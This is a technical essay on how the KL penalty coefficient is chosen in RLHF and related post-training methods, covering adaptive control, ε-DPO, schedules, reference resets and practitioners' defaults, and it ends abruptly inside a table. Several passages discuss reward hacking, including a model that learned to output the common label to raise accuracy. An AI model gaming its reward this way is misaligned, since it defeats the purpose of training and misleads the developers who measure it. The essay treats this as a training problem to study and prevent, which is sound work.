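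One remedy for windup is to limit β. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) kept β between 0.02 and 0.15 when they trained Llama 3.2 models with GRPO to analyse scientific arguments. They set a KL target of 0.03 and left β unchanged while the measured KL was within 20% of it, between 0.024 and 0.036. Above that range they multiplied β by 1.5, and below it they divided β by 1.5. At that rate, β could cross its whole range in five updates.

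A target of 0.03 is far below 8 nats, but it is plausible as an average per token, because it would come to 7.5 nats over a response of 250 tokens. If it applied to whole responses, a Gaussian reward with σ_r = 1 would need a β of about 4 to meet it at the optimum, far above the limit of 0.15. Once β reaches a limit, it acts as a fixed coefficient and the controller no longer controls the KL divergence. Limits therefore bring back the scale problem that the controller was meant to avoid, since how strong a penalty of 0.15 is depends on the scale of the reward.

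Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona write that adaptive penalties prevent reward hacking while keeping responses varied. Their ablations removed parts of the reward and the written reasoning, but not the controller, so they don't test this claim. One result suggests that a KL target isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. On a task where 98% of the test items had the same correct label, removing the reward for consistent reasoning raised accuracy from 71% to 99.5% but lowered the F1 score, which also depends on the rare labels, from 43 to 33. They interpret this to mean that the model was giving the common label. A model can learn such a shortcut without moving far from its starting point.

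### A separate coefficient for each preference pair

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without generating responses, so a controller has no running measurement of the KL divergence over the model's samples to use. Researchers have instead adjusted β based on the model's behavior on those pairs. β-DPO (Wu and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that β should depend on the quality of each pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that β-DPO nevertheless sets one value per batch, using the average gap in implied reward between chosen and rejected responses, so the result depends on how the training code divides the data into batches.

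ε-DPO chooses a β for each preference pair by comparing the current β with a slightly lower value, β/(1 + ε), and a slightly higher one, β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small positive number. Training a model for each value would take too much compute, so ε-DPO estimates the other two models from the tilted posterior. If the current model is the optimum for β, its log-probabilities differ from the reference model's by r/β plus a constant, where r is the reward. Dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies the reward term by 1 + ε. For the lower β, ε-DPO therefore moves the current model's scores for each next token further from the reference model's scores, by a fraction ε of the gap between them. For the higher β, it moves them closer by the same fraction. DPO already calculates both sets of scores, so the estimate needs no extra passes through either model.

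They then compare the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one under the three models. If these odds rise steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If they fall steadily, it gets the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same. If the estimate were exact for whole responses, this test would show only whether training had already moved the model towards the chosen response. Because they rescale the probabilities token by token, the result can differ.

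As in any DPO run, raising β for a pair reduces the change in the model's log-odds needed to fit that pair. It also makes the loss steeper while the model still favours the rejected response, so the pair has more influence on the next update. In the DPO loss, β multiplies the change in log-odds just as the rationality coefficient κ multiplies a reward gap. Lee and colleagues therefore describe β as the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts the raters' choices, although it is still a temperature for the language model.

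On that reading, ε-DPO tends to treat a label as more reliable when the model has moved against it. This helps when the pair is difficult and the label is right, but it also makes the model learn a rater's mistakes faster. Horter and colleagues' method for biased raters uses outside information about each label, which ε-DPO doesn't have.

Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO outperformed β-DPO and most other DPO variants on chatbot benchmarks. In a separate comparison on a 2-billion-parameter model, it gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. These results support adjusting β for each pair, but they don't show that each value measures the strength of the evidence in that pair. Because training uses several coefficients at once, its target is no longer the tilted posterior for any single β.

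The method also changes the general level of β over time, because the average of the values chosen for one batch becomes the starting value for the next. With ε = 0.01, if three-quarters of the pairs get the lower value and the rest get the higher one, β falls by about 0.5% per update and halves in roughly 140 updates. The method has no KL budget to stop this, so β keeps falling as long as most pairs get the lower value.

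## Should the coefficient follow a schedule?

With a fixed reward and a fixed reference model, the tilted posterior depends only on the current value of β. A run that lowers β from 1 to 0.1 ends with the same optimum as a run that uses 0.1 throughout. A schedule can therefore help only by changing the path training takes, or by matching β to evidence that improves during training.

The idealised run, in which the model is a tilted posterior at every moment, shows how much the path of β can matter when training stops early. With a changing β, the evidence weight λ grows at a rate of 1 − βλ per unit of training. The table covers a run of 5.5 units, split into two halves, with Gaussian rewards and σ_r = 1.

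| β in the first half | β in the second half | Final evidence weight | KL reached (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Raising β halfway through training undoes most of what the low value achieved, while lowering it halfway leaves the model behind one trained with the low value from the start. But all four models lie on the same curve of tilted posteriors, so a constant β of 0.1 with a suitable stopping time could have produced any of them. A schedule can beat every constant coefficient only through an effect that the idealised run leaves out, such as the model ceasing to sample some good responses.

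### Lowering β as the evidence improves

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) makes the clearest argument for a schedule. It addresses a problem in Q-learning, an algorithm for an agent that moves between states and incurs a cost at each step. Q-learning estimates the total future cost of each action in each state. It updates each estimate by adding the cost just observed to the lowest estimate in the next state. Early estimates are noisy, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, an error the agent later has to unlearn. If nine actions have the same true cost and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is on average 1.5 below the truth.

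Their algorithm, G-learning, replaces the minimum with a softer average that starts from a prior policy ρ. In the notation used here, where λ is the inverse temperature that they call β, the update after taking action a in state s is

G(s, a) ← (1 − α) G(s, a) + α [c − (γ/λ) log Σ ρ(a′) exp(−λ G(s′, a′))]

G is the estimated future cost, including the KL penalty on later actions. Here c is the observed cost, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and γ discounts future costs. The corresponding policy is proportional to ρ(a) exp(−λ G(s, a)), which is the tilted posterior with −G as the reward.

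When λ is near zero, the logarithmic term is the average estimate under the prior. When λ is very large, it is the minimum, and G-learning becomes Q-learning. In the example with nine equal actions, λ = 0.1 reduces the average error from 1.5 to about 0.04. But a small λ also makes estimated future costs higher than they would be under the best policy, because it averages over bad actions. A very large λ makes the estimates too low, so some λ in between gives an unbiased update. Fox and colleagues prove that this value exists but can't calculate it without already knowing the solution to the learning problem.

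In practice they used λ = kt, where t is the number of updates so far. The KL coefficient is then 1/(kt), which starts at infinity and falls towards zero. They chose k from five short preliminary runs on each task. The main tasks used an 8 × 8 grid with walls, in which the agent sometimes slid to a neighbouring square.

| Cost of a step | k | β after 250,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
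| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Mean between 1 and 3, standard deviation 4 | 0.00005 | 0.08 |

The best schedule lowered β more slowly when the costs were noisier, as we would expect if β should track the quality of the evidence. Over 100 runs on each of the two noisy tasks, Fox and colleagues found that G-learning beat Q-learning and three Q-learning variants on the bias of its estimates, their average error and the cost of the learned policy. An agent that always averaged over the prior did better than Q-learning at first and worse later. Tying λ to the size of recent prediction errors gave results similar to those of the linear schedule.

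The argument applies to RLHF only when the evidence improves during training. Developers usually fit the reward model beforehand and then leave it unchanged. Its scores may become less reliable as the language model moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on, which would justify raising β. If developers collect new labels during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did, they have a reason to lower β. Suppose random errors make up half the variance of the scores, so that the correction for them doubles β. If new labels then cut the error variance to a tenth, the correction multiplies β by only 1.1. Perfect labels would bring the multiplier to 1, so better evidence never justifies taking β to zero. G-learning can take its coefficient to zero because its prior in these experiments chose actions uniformly at random, and nobody wants to preserve that behaviour in the finished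 agent. A language model's prior is worth preserving because it contains most of what the model knows about writing.

### Lowering β to preserve variety

Developers who lower β during RLHF usually do so for a different reason, similar to the one for cooling slowly in simulated annealing. Simulated annealing starts its search at a high temperature, where it accepts many imperfect solutions, then cools slowly so that it doesn't settle on the first good one it finds. A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own samples, so if it concentrates on one approach too early, it may never discover a better one. A larger β at the start keeps its samples varied for longer.

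The analogy to annealing is limited because a hot annealing process explores almost everything, while a high β only keeps the model near the reference model. It preserves approaches that the reference model already uses but does not encourage those the reference model almost never uses.

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested a decaying coefficient on models that turn questions into database queries. They trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, with a variant of GRPO. One run used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that. The other used β = 0 throughout.

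| | Decaying β | β = 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Entropy at the end | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy with greedy decoding | 2.09 points higher | |
| Accuracy with a majority vote of 16 samples | 1.96 points higher | |

Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the model trained with the schedule kept improving beyond step 100. Both runs finished with the same objective, so if the schedule caused the difference, it did so by changing the path that training took.

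The evidence is thin, however. Kakkar and colleagues show one run for each setting and report no repeats or error bars. The 2.09-point difference amounts to 32 of the 1,534 test questions. If two models near 68% accuracy made unrelated errors, the choice of test questions alone would give the difference between their scores a standard error of 1.7 points. Comparing the models on the same questions is more precise, but it doesn't account for differences between training runs. For the 31-billion-parameter model, Kakkar and colleagues say the schedule gave the best trajectory, but they give no comparable figures. That model's entropy was only 0.17 before training, so there was less variety to protect.

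The comparison also lacks a run with a small constant β, so it can't show that the decay helped. A constant penalty may be enough to preserve variety. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report on long training runs, found that a constant β of 0.0001 slowed entropy collapse compared with no penalty.

*KDRL* (2025) compared a decaying coefficient with constant ones. It reduced β by a fixed amount at each step until it reached a minimum, and this schedule gave the best overall performance. But its KL term pulls the model towards a teacher model instead of its own starting point, so lowering β moves training from imitating the teacher to earning reward. In the posterior reading, the teacher is the prior, and following it early on is useful because it is better than the starting model. That reason doesn't apply to an ordinary reference model, which is the starting model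 itself.

### Replacing the reference model

A developer can also change the target without touching β, by replacing the reference model with the current model partway through training. Suppose the first round uses reward r₁ and coefficient β₁ and reaches its optimum:

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁)

If π₁ becomes the reference for a second round, that round's optimum is

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r₂(y)/β₂) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂)

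If every round uses the same reward, the inverse temperatures add. Five rounds at β = 0.5 give an evidence weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one round at β = 0.1. Replacing the reference therefore acts as a schedule even when β is constant, because n rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/n. The table shows the result for Gaussian rewards with σ_r = 1.

| Rounds at β = 0.5 | Equivalent single β | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
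|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 50 |

Training code normally logs only the divergence from the latest reference. In this example, the log would show 2 nats at the end of every round while the model moved 50 nats from where it started. (The addition is exact for the KL divergence. With GRPO's penalty, whose optimum isn't the tilted posterior, it holds only approximately.)

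The addition makes sense as inference when each round's reward comes from new, independent evidence. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the posterior from one round is the prior for the next. But five rounds with the same reward model count the same evidence five times.

Iterated RLHF, in which developers alternate between collecting labels and training, can fall between these cases. Suppose they retrain the reward model before each of five rounds on all the labels collected so far, and also update the reference policy. A label from the first round then influences all five rewards, while a label from the last round influences only one. New labels on the same question can also be redundant. If two batches of raters both prefer A by 3 to 1, adding the two rewards at β = 1 gives odds of 9 to 1, which is right only if the batches provide independent evidence about which answer is better.

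Keeping the original reference avoids the double counting, because each new reward model replaces the previous one. It also makes mistakes easier to correct. Suppose the first reward model wrongly scores A above B by 1, and the second correctly scores B above A by 1. At β = 0.5 with the original reference, the log-odds of B over A end the second round 2 nats above their prior value. If the reference moves to the first round's policy, the two rounds cancel and the log-odds return to their prior value. Fox and colleagues made a similar argument for a fixed prior when they compared G-learning with Ψ-learning, a related method that builds each policy on the last. They observed that Ψ-learning has to unlearn penalties that came from early noise.

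### What reference resets have achieved

Resets became popular for training on verifiable rewards after ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to cover later work, reports ProRL's explanation that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore periodically copies a recent version of the model into the reference and restarts the optimiser.

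*Scaling Up RL*, which shares authors with ProRL, describes eight consecutive runs with such resets on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, at β = 0.0001. The runs took about 16,000 GPU hours. Compared with the starting model, average scores rose by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from learning to format answers as the puzzles required.

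These gains don't isolate the effect of the resets, because between runs the team also added instruction-following data, penalised responses that failed to end, doubled the number of samples per prompt and later lengthened the context window. The closest thing to a test is the step from the first run to the second, which kept the same training set-up. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve. But the reset both restarted the optimiser and replaced the reference, so either change could have helped.

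Adding inverse temperatures can't explain the improvement. With a pass/fail reward, β = 0.0001 already adds 10,000 nats to the log-odds of passing, so the target pass rate is almost 100% and further rounds can't raise it much. It's also surprising that the penalty could dominate, since at this coefficient a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 from the reward.

The sudden spikes in KL before some of the resets in *Scaling Up RL* may have come from its estimator, k3, which contains the ratio of the reference model's probability to the current model's. If the current model samples something 10,000 times less likely than it was under the reference model, k3 is nearly 10,000 and the penalty is about 1, as large as a typical advantage. A few such samples could produce a spike. Replacing the reference model with the current one returns the ratio to 1. If this is what happened, a more stable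 estimator might have helped as much as a reset.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets with a learned reward. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the gold standard and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary.

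| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They tuned β separately for each method. For the Pythia models, they searched between 0.03 and 0.10 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. This difference roughly matches the addition rule, which makes five rounds at 0.3 equivalent to one round at 0.06.

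Ackermann and colleagues then tested whether resetting the reference model works only because it is equivalent to lowering β over time. For Pythia 1B, no constant β matched the resets. They also kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, which gives each round the same optimum as the corresponding reset round, provided that each round converges. This schedule did noticeably better than a constant β but worse than the resets. Since the optima were the same in theory, they attribute the remaining difference to the path the model takes during training. After a reset, the penalty keeps the model near where the previous round ended, while the β/i schedule keeps pulling it towards the original model.

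In their measurements, the proxy reward model became more accurate on the model's own responses late in each round, after the reward had levelled off. They connect this to flatter optima, where small changes to the model barely alter its reward. If they are right, long rounds lead the model to responses that the reward model scores correctly, and the next round starts with better evidence without retraining the reward model. Long rounds take more compute, though, because resets needed many more training steps.

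The advantage didn't carry over to a second task. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and early stopping, three sizes of Qwen 2.5 won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons when trained with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also changed DPO's results on the summarisation task by less than two points in either direction.

### A reference that follows the model

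*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and changes the reference with every response. The model being trained answers a prompt. The original model then reads both and writes a corrected version, copying whatever is already right. Instead of a KL penalty, training uses a loss that makes the corrected text more probable, applied only when the correction earns a higher reward than the answer.

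The constraint weakens by itself as the model improves, because there is less for the original model to correct. Late in training, fewer than 10% of its corrections led to a higher reward. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming, reward rose steadily with this method while the model kept moving further from its starting point. With an ordinary KL penalty, divergence and reward both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward eventually collapsed.

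The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on four Python benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.3% with DAPO. Training took 26.3 hours instead of 17.8 because the original model had to rewrite the answers. The corrected answers are also extra training examples, so the gain may come from better solutions rather than from loosening the constraint. The Llama tests favour methods that tolerate large changes, because Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with the default KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty to restore stability.

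Most of the posterior interpretation doesn't apply to this method. The original model supplies corrections instead of a fixed distribution that the reward can update. These corrections depend on what the current model has just written and, in the programming tests, on the reward that the answer received. The weight on the new loss therefore isn't a temperature, and no formula converts a difference in reward into nats of log-odds. The method also uses the reward twice, to train the model and to decide which corrections count.

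When no correction earns a higher reward, the constraint disappears, as with β = 0. A KL penalty would still discourage the model from losing variety or changing its style in ways that the reward doesn't measure. The refiner can't prevent such changes unless correcting them raises the reward.

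## What values do practitioners use, and how do they choose them?

Published KL coefficients range from 0.0001 to above 0.1, and many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have no KL penalty. Developers typically either start from the default in their training library or try several values and keep the one that produces the model with the best human ratings or benchmark scores.

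### InstructGPT's sweep

The clearest early comparison of coefficients comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fitted a 6-billion-parameter reward model to labelers' rankings, then used PPO with β = 0.02 to train versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They also tried other coefficients and had labelers rate the results from 1 to 7. Ratings were best at around β = 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at β = 0 and β = 2.

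If the reward was in units of the raters' log-odds, β = 0.02 counts each fitted preference as 50 independent raters, and β = 2 counts it as half a rater. A 70% preference then adds 42 nats to the model's log-odds at β = 0.02 and 0.4 at β = 2. People preferred the β = 0.02 model, whose objective greatly exaggerated their stated preferences. However, for a Gaussian reward with σ_r = 1, the optimum at β = 2 is an eighth of a nat from the reference model, so the labelers who rated the β = 2 model may have been rating something close to the model before reinforcement learning.

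The poor ratings at β = 0 are harder to explain. In the idealised run that stopped after 5.5 units of training, coefficients of 0.02 and 0 produced nearly the same model. InstructGPT's training must have gone much further than that, or responded to the penalty in a way the idealised run leaves out. The best value was also found at only one length of training, 256,000 responses in 500 updates, and with an objective that contained a second anchor besides the KL penalty.

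Besides applying a KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model during PPO to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, because reinforcement learning had made the models worse at standard language tests. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9 when given a few examples. The PPO model scored 48.1 without this extra training and 58.3 with it.

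"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether a larger β could replace the pretraining text mixed into RLHF to reduce losses on benchmarks. The experiment removed that text from the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training, used the original GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised β as far as 2. Benchmark scores still fell, and the reward dropped sharply. The losses probably remained because training measures KL divergence only on responses to its own prompts. A large β keeps the model near the reference model on those prompts but doesn't directly limit how it answers others.

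### Running a sweep

Developers usually space the coefficients in a sweep by a roughly constant factor, as in 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Under the Gaussian formula, dividing β by three multiplies the KL divergence of the optimum by nine, whatever the starting value. Equal steps, such as 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, would cluster the values at the upper end of the range and leave a large gap below them.

The next step is to plot each run's reward against its KL divergence. If runs with neighbouring values of β end at the same divergence, β probably isn't limiting how far they move, and training length or the learning rate may matter more. If one run has a lower reward than another at the same divergence, some of its movement away from the reference model didn't raise the reward.

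Developers can't use the proxy reward to choose between the runs, because at the optimum it never falls when β is lowered. A developer who did so would tend to pick the smallest coefficient in every sweep, even where over-optimisation had set in. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to choose among models trained only on demonstrations, because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. They used human ratings to choose the final versions of the models that PPO had trained against that reward model.

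Using human ratings to tell similar models apart is expensive because it takes many comparisons. If one model wins 55% of comparisons against another in the long run, evaluators need about 400 comparisons to put that result two standard errors from an even split. A judge model is cheaper, but it can share the reward model's mistakes.

When the reward is verifiable, developers often choose the coefficient by the model's accuracy on problems outside the training set. Thinking Machines recommends starting at 0.05 and adjusting the coefficient according to the reward curves. Those curves don't show whether the model has become worse at other tasks, so tests outside the training domain are useful. Choosing among many runs by their score on the final benchmark inflates that score. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, warns that repeated selection of this kind would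 make learning hard to distinguish from adaptation to the test.

During each run, developers watch for sudden growth in the KL divergence. Lambert says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The k3 estimator can also spike on its own, so it helps to log k1 as well before concluding that the model has changed.

### Trying other coefficients without retraining

Training a model for every coefficient is expensive. Decoding-time realignment, which Tianlin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates the other models by mixing the outputs of one trained model and its reference. Suppose π_β is the tilted posterior for a coefficient β, and m is a mixing weight. Then

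π_ref(y)^(1−m) × π_β(y)^m ∝ π_ref(y) exp(m r(y)/β)

The right-hand side is the tilted posterior with coefficient β/m. Setting m to 0.5 doubles the coefficient, and setting it to 2 halves it. In the three-response example, an equal mix of the reference model and the optimum for β = 0.5 gives the optimum for β = 1.

Doing this calculation over every possible response is infeasible, so the method applies it one token at a time. A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Adding 1 − m times the reference model's logits to m times the trained model's logits therefore multiplies the probabilities as the formula requires. ε-DPO uses the same technique to estimate models at slightly higher and lower coefficients.

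The result is only approximate, because the value of a token depends on what the model will write afterwards. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference model, another always leads to 0.5, and the reference model uses both equally often. The exact posterior at β = 1 chooses the first opening 53% of the time. Mixing the reference model with the optimum for β = 0.1, at m = 0.1, raises this to 61%. The β = 0.1 optimum strongly favors the first opening because it almost always goes on to get the reward of 1, and the mix keeps part of this preference although it gets that reward less reliably.

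The formula also assumes that the trained model reached its optimum. In the idealised run, a model trained at β = 0.001 stops with the evidence weight of β = 0.18, so mixing it equally with the reference gives approximately β = 0.36, not 0.002. Developers can still compare outputs at several values of m to decide whether they want the reward to have more or less influence, then retrain at a more suitable setting. Using the mix permanently would mean running both models for every token.

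### Library defaults

Many developers first encounter β as a default setting. Swift's *RLHF* page lists one fine-tuning library's defaults for several methods, including PPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from single responses labelled good or bad), and CPO and SimPO (relatives of DPO that need no reference model). Lambert gives the setting in open-instruct, a training library from the Allen Institute for AI.

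| Library and method | Default | What the number multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, PPO | 0.05 | KL penalty |
| Swift, PPO | 0.05 | KL penalty |
| Swift, DPO and KTO | 0.1 | Log-ratio to the reference model |
| Swift, CPO | 0.1 | Implicit reward, with no reference model |
| Swift, SimPO | 2.0 | Implicit reward, with no reference model |
| open-instruct | 0.05 | KL penalty, placed in the loss |
| Thinking Machines | 0, with 0.05 as the suggested start | KL penalty, placed in each token's advantage |

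The value 0.05 appears four times, but it doesn't mean the same thing each time. Swift leaves PPO's rewards unnormalised by default, while Thinking Machines' examples use rewards of 0 and 1. The number probably recurs more because projects copy it from each other than because they agree about how strong the evidence is.

SimPO's beta of 2.0 isn't a KL coefficient. In Swift's version of ORPO, another preference method, beta sets the weight of a different loss term. Someone who switches methods and keeps the old beta may therefore change something unrelated to the KL divergence.

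Defaults also change. TRL replaced its adaptive controller with a fixed coefficient of 0.05. According to Shah and colleagues, the Prime-RL library appears to have removed its KL term entirely. Libraries that keep the term may place it differently. In VeRL, one option moves the penalty into the reward, while OpenRLHF puts it there when the KL-loss option is off. Copying a coefficient from one library to another without checking these options can change the objective.

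### Dropping the penalty

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model of that name, describes reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards on maths, science, code and tool use. Its developers based their algorithm on GRPO and a technique called IcePop, but removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". They give no other reason, which is consistent with Lambert's account of this recipe.

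GLM-5's formula still contains a β, set to 2, but uses it to filter out tokens. Large systems often generate responses with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. GLM-5's algorithm divides one probability by the other and ignores the token if the ratio is below 1/2 or above 2. β sets the width of that range and doesn't involve the starting model, so it isn't a temperature on the reward.

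Lambert also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. K2 does have a reference but replaces it each round, so the reference doesn't permanently anchor the policy to its starting point. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the same design in Kimi K1.5. It proves that a simplified version of the algorithm comes close to the highest possible reward, and the proof relies on replacing the reference.

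The most informative case is TMax, a recipe for training small models to complete tasks in a computer terminal (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, *Tmax*, 2026). The team trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their best 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Lambert, a co-author, says in a lecture that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. The lecture doesn't include figures for either effect. At the optimum, any KL penalty lowers the training reward unless the reference model already earns the maximum, so a comparison of benchmark scores would be better evidence for removing the penalty than the lower reward alone.

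Lambert explains why the team cared more about a mismatch between the model that wrote a response and the model that learns from it than about drift from the starting model. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish one task, and the responses used for training often come from an older copy of the model or from the separate generating program. The instabilities in TMax grew worse beyond ten turns and didn't occur below five. A penalty on distance from the starting model doesn't directly correct this mismatch.

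TMax therefore uses DPPO, an algorithm that estimates how far apart the two models' probabilities are for each token and ignores tokens where the gap is too large. GLM-5's rule works similarly. Like PPO's clipping, these rules limit individual updates rather than the whole run. They include neither a prior nor a weight on the reward as evidence.

Dropping the penalty also has practical advantages that don't depend on how reliable the reward is. Shah and colleagues report that the team behind DAPO, a variant of GRPO, argued against KL regularisation because it restricts exploration and takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, the reference copy of a 9-billion-parameter model occupies about 18 gigabytes, and the training code has to run that copy on every response.

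A recipe without a KL penalty may still need a way to restore skills that training degrades. GLM-5's developers trained in several stages and found that optimising for one objective after another could gradually degrade earlier skills. In a final stage, they used the finished models from previous stages as teachers. The model generates responses, and each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own. That advantage is the negative of the k1 estimator with the teacher as the reference, so this stage pulls the model towards the teacher. This is close to applying a KL penalty alone, without a reward, after the reward-based training has finished.

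### Where a penalty remains

Practitioners still usually reserve the KL penalty for reinforcement learning on tasks without an objective check. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) links this use to reward hacking and cites several large projects that trained on verifiable tasks without the penalty. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, as a large recipe that kept it, so the division between learned and verifiable rewards isn't strict.

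Mittal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, and found that lower values of β led to higher and more stable scores on the Math-500 test. But in many of these runs, they had raised the reference model's probabilities to a power to make its most probable responses even more probable, and training towards this sharpened distribution was unstable by itself. A larger β pulled the model more strongly towards that distribution, so the results are weak evidence about a penalty that pulls towards the unmodified starting model.

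Shah and colleagues found that whether a KL penalty helps can depend on how old the training responses are. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs from its own current responses, training with no penalty worked best. When the same model trained on number puzzles with responses roughly 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training became unstable without a penalty, and a KL coefficient of 0.005 prevented this. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems with responses about 10 updates old showed the same pattern. They add that regularly replacing the reference model can close the remaining performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

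*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also keeps a KL penalty for stability. In small tasks where the reward arrived only at the end, GRPO without the penalty got worse as training continued, so the paper gave its GRPO baseline a coefficient of 0.04. These models started from random parameters, with no pretrained model to preserve. The penalty measured distance from the model that had just generated the responses, so it again limits how fast the model changes and does not supply a prior. For language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the paper used a coefficient of 0.001 for both GRPO and its new method.

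The table compares these choices with some from earlier sections. The rows marked "history" are older than 2025 and don't show current practice.

| System or experiment | Date | β | Reward and scale | KL term | Stated reason or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues | 2019, history | Adjusted during training | Learned, variance 1 | Log-ratio in the reward | Target of 6 to 10 nats, to make runs comparable |
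| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 2022, history | 0.02 | Learned from rankings | KL penalty in the reward | Human ratings, best at about 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues | 2022, history | 0.001 | Learned from comparisons | KL penalty in the reward | Suspected that no penalty was necessary |
| NVIDIA's long training runs | 2025 | 0.0001 | Mostly verifiable | k3, with reference resets | Slower loss of entropy than at β = 0 |
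| Training on old responses, Shah and colleagues | 2025 | 0.005 | Verifiable | k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss | Prevented instability |
| Reddit summaries, Ackermann and colleagues | 2026 | 0.03 to 0.10 searched | Learned | Penalty with a fixed reference | Tuned for each model |
| GSM8K, *Target Policy Optimization* | 2026 | 0.001 | 0 or 1 | KL penalty | Same value for both methods |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | 2026 | 0 | Pass/fail | None | Faster improvement |
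| TMax, Ivison and colleagues | 2026 | 0 | Task tests, some with graded thresholds | None | A small penalty had lowered the reward |

The positive coefficients in this table can't be compared directly, because the rewards and the forms of the KL term differ. For example, InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 and the 0.001 used for Anthropic's assistant would give the reward the same weight if InstructGPT's rewards varied 20 times as much as Anthropic's.

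### Tuning or reasoning about evidence?

None of these projects calculated β from the reliability of its raters, the number of its labels or the error rate of its checks. Ouyang and colleagues came closest to measuring how much weight the reward deserved, because they had people judge the results of giving it more or less weight. SafeBayes similarly chooses an exponent by testing predictions, but one set of human ratings at a fixed training length is a much rougher test. Ouyang and colleagues were still tuning β, and their method gives no rule for setting it in a new project whose raters are twice as noisy.

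*Terminal-RSI* writes out the tilted posterior in an appendix and is unusually clear that this formula describes training with a KL penalty, which its own training doesn't use.

The argument for dropping the penalty that comes nearest to reasoning about evidence is that checks are harder to exploit than learned rewards. To see what coefficient a check's reliability would justify, suppose that half of the reference model's answers to a question are correct, and that the check gives the wrong result with probability e whether the answer is right or wrong. An answer that passes is then correct with probability 1 − e, and one that fails is correct with probability e. Suppose the target is the reference model's distribution given that the answer is correct, as far as the check can tell. A passing answer should then gain a factor of (1 − e)/e over a failing one. With a reward of 1 for a pass and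 0 for a fail, this requires

β = 1/log((1 − e)/e)

| Error rate of the check | β that this target requires |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 |
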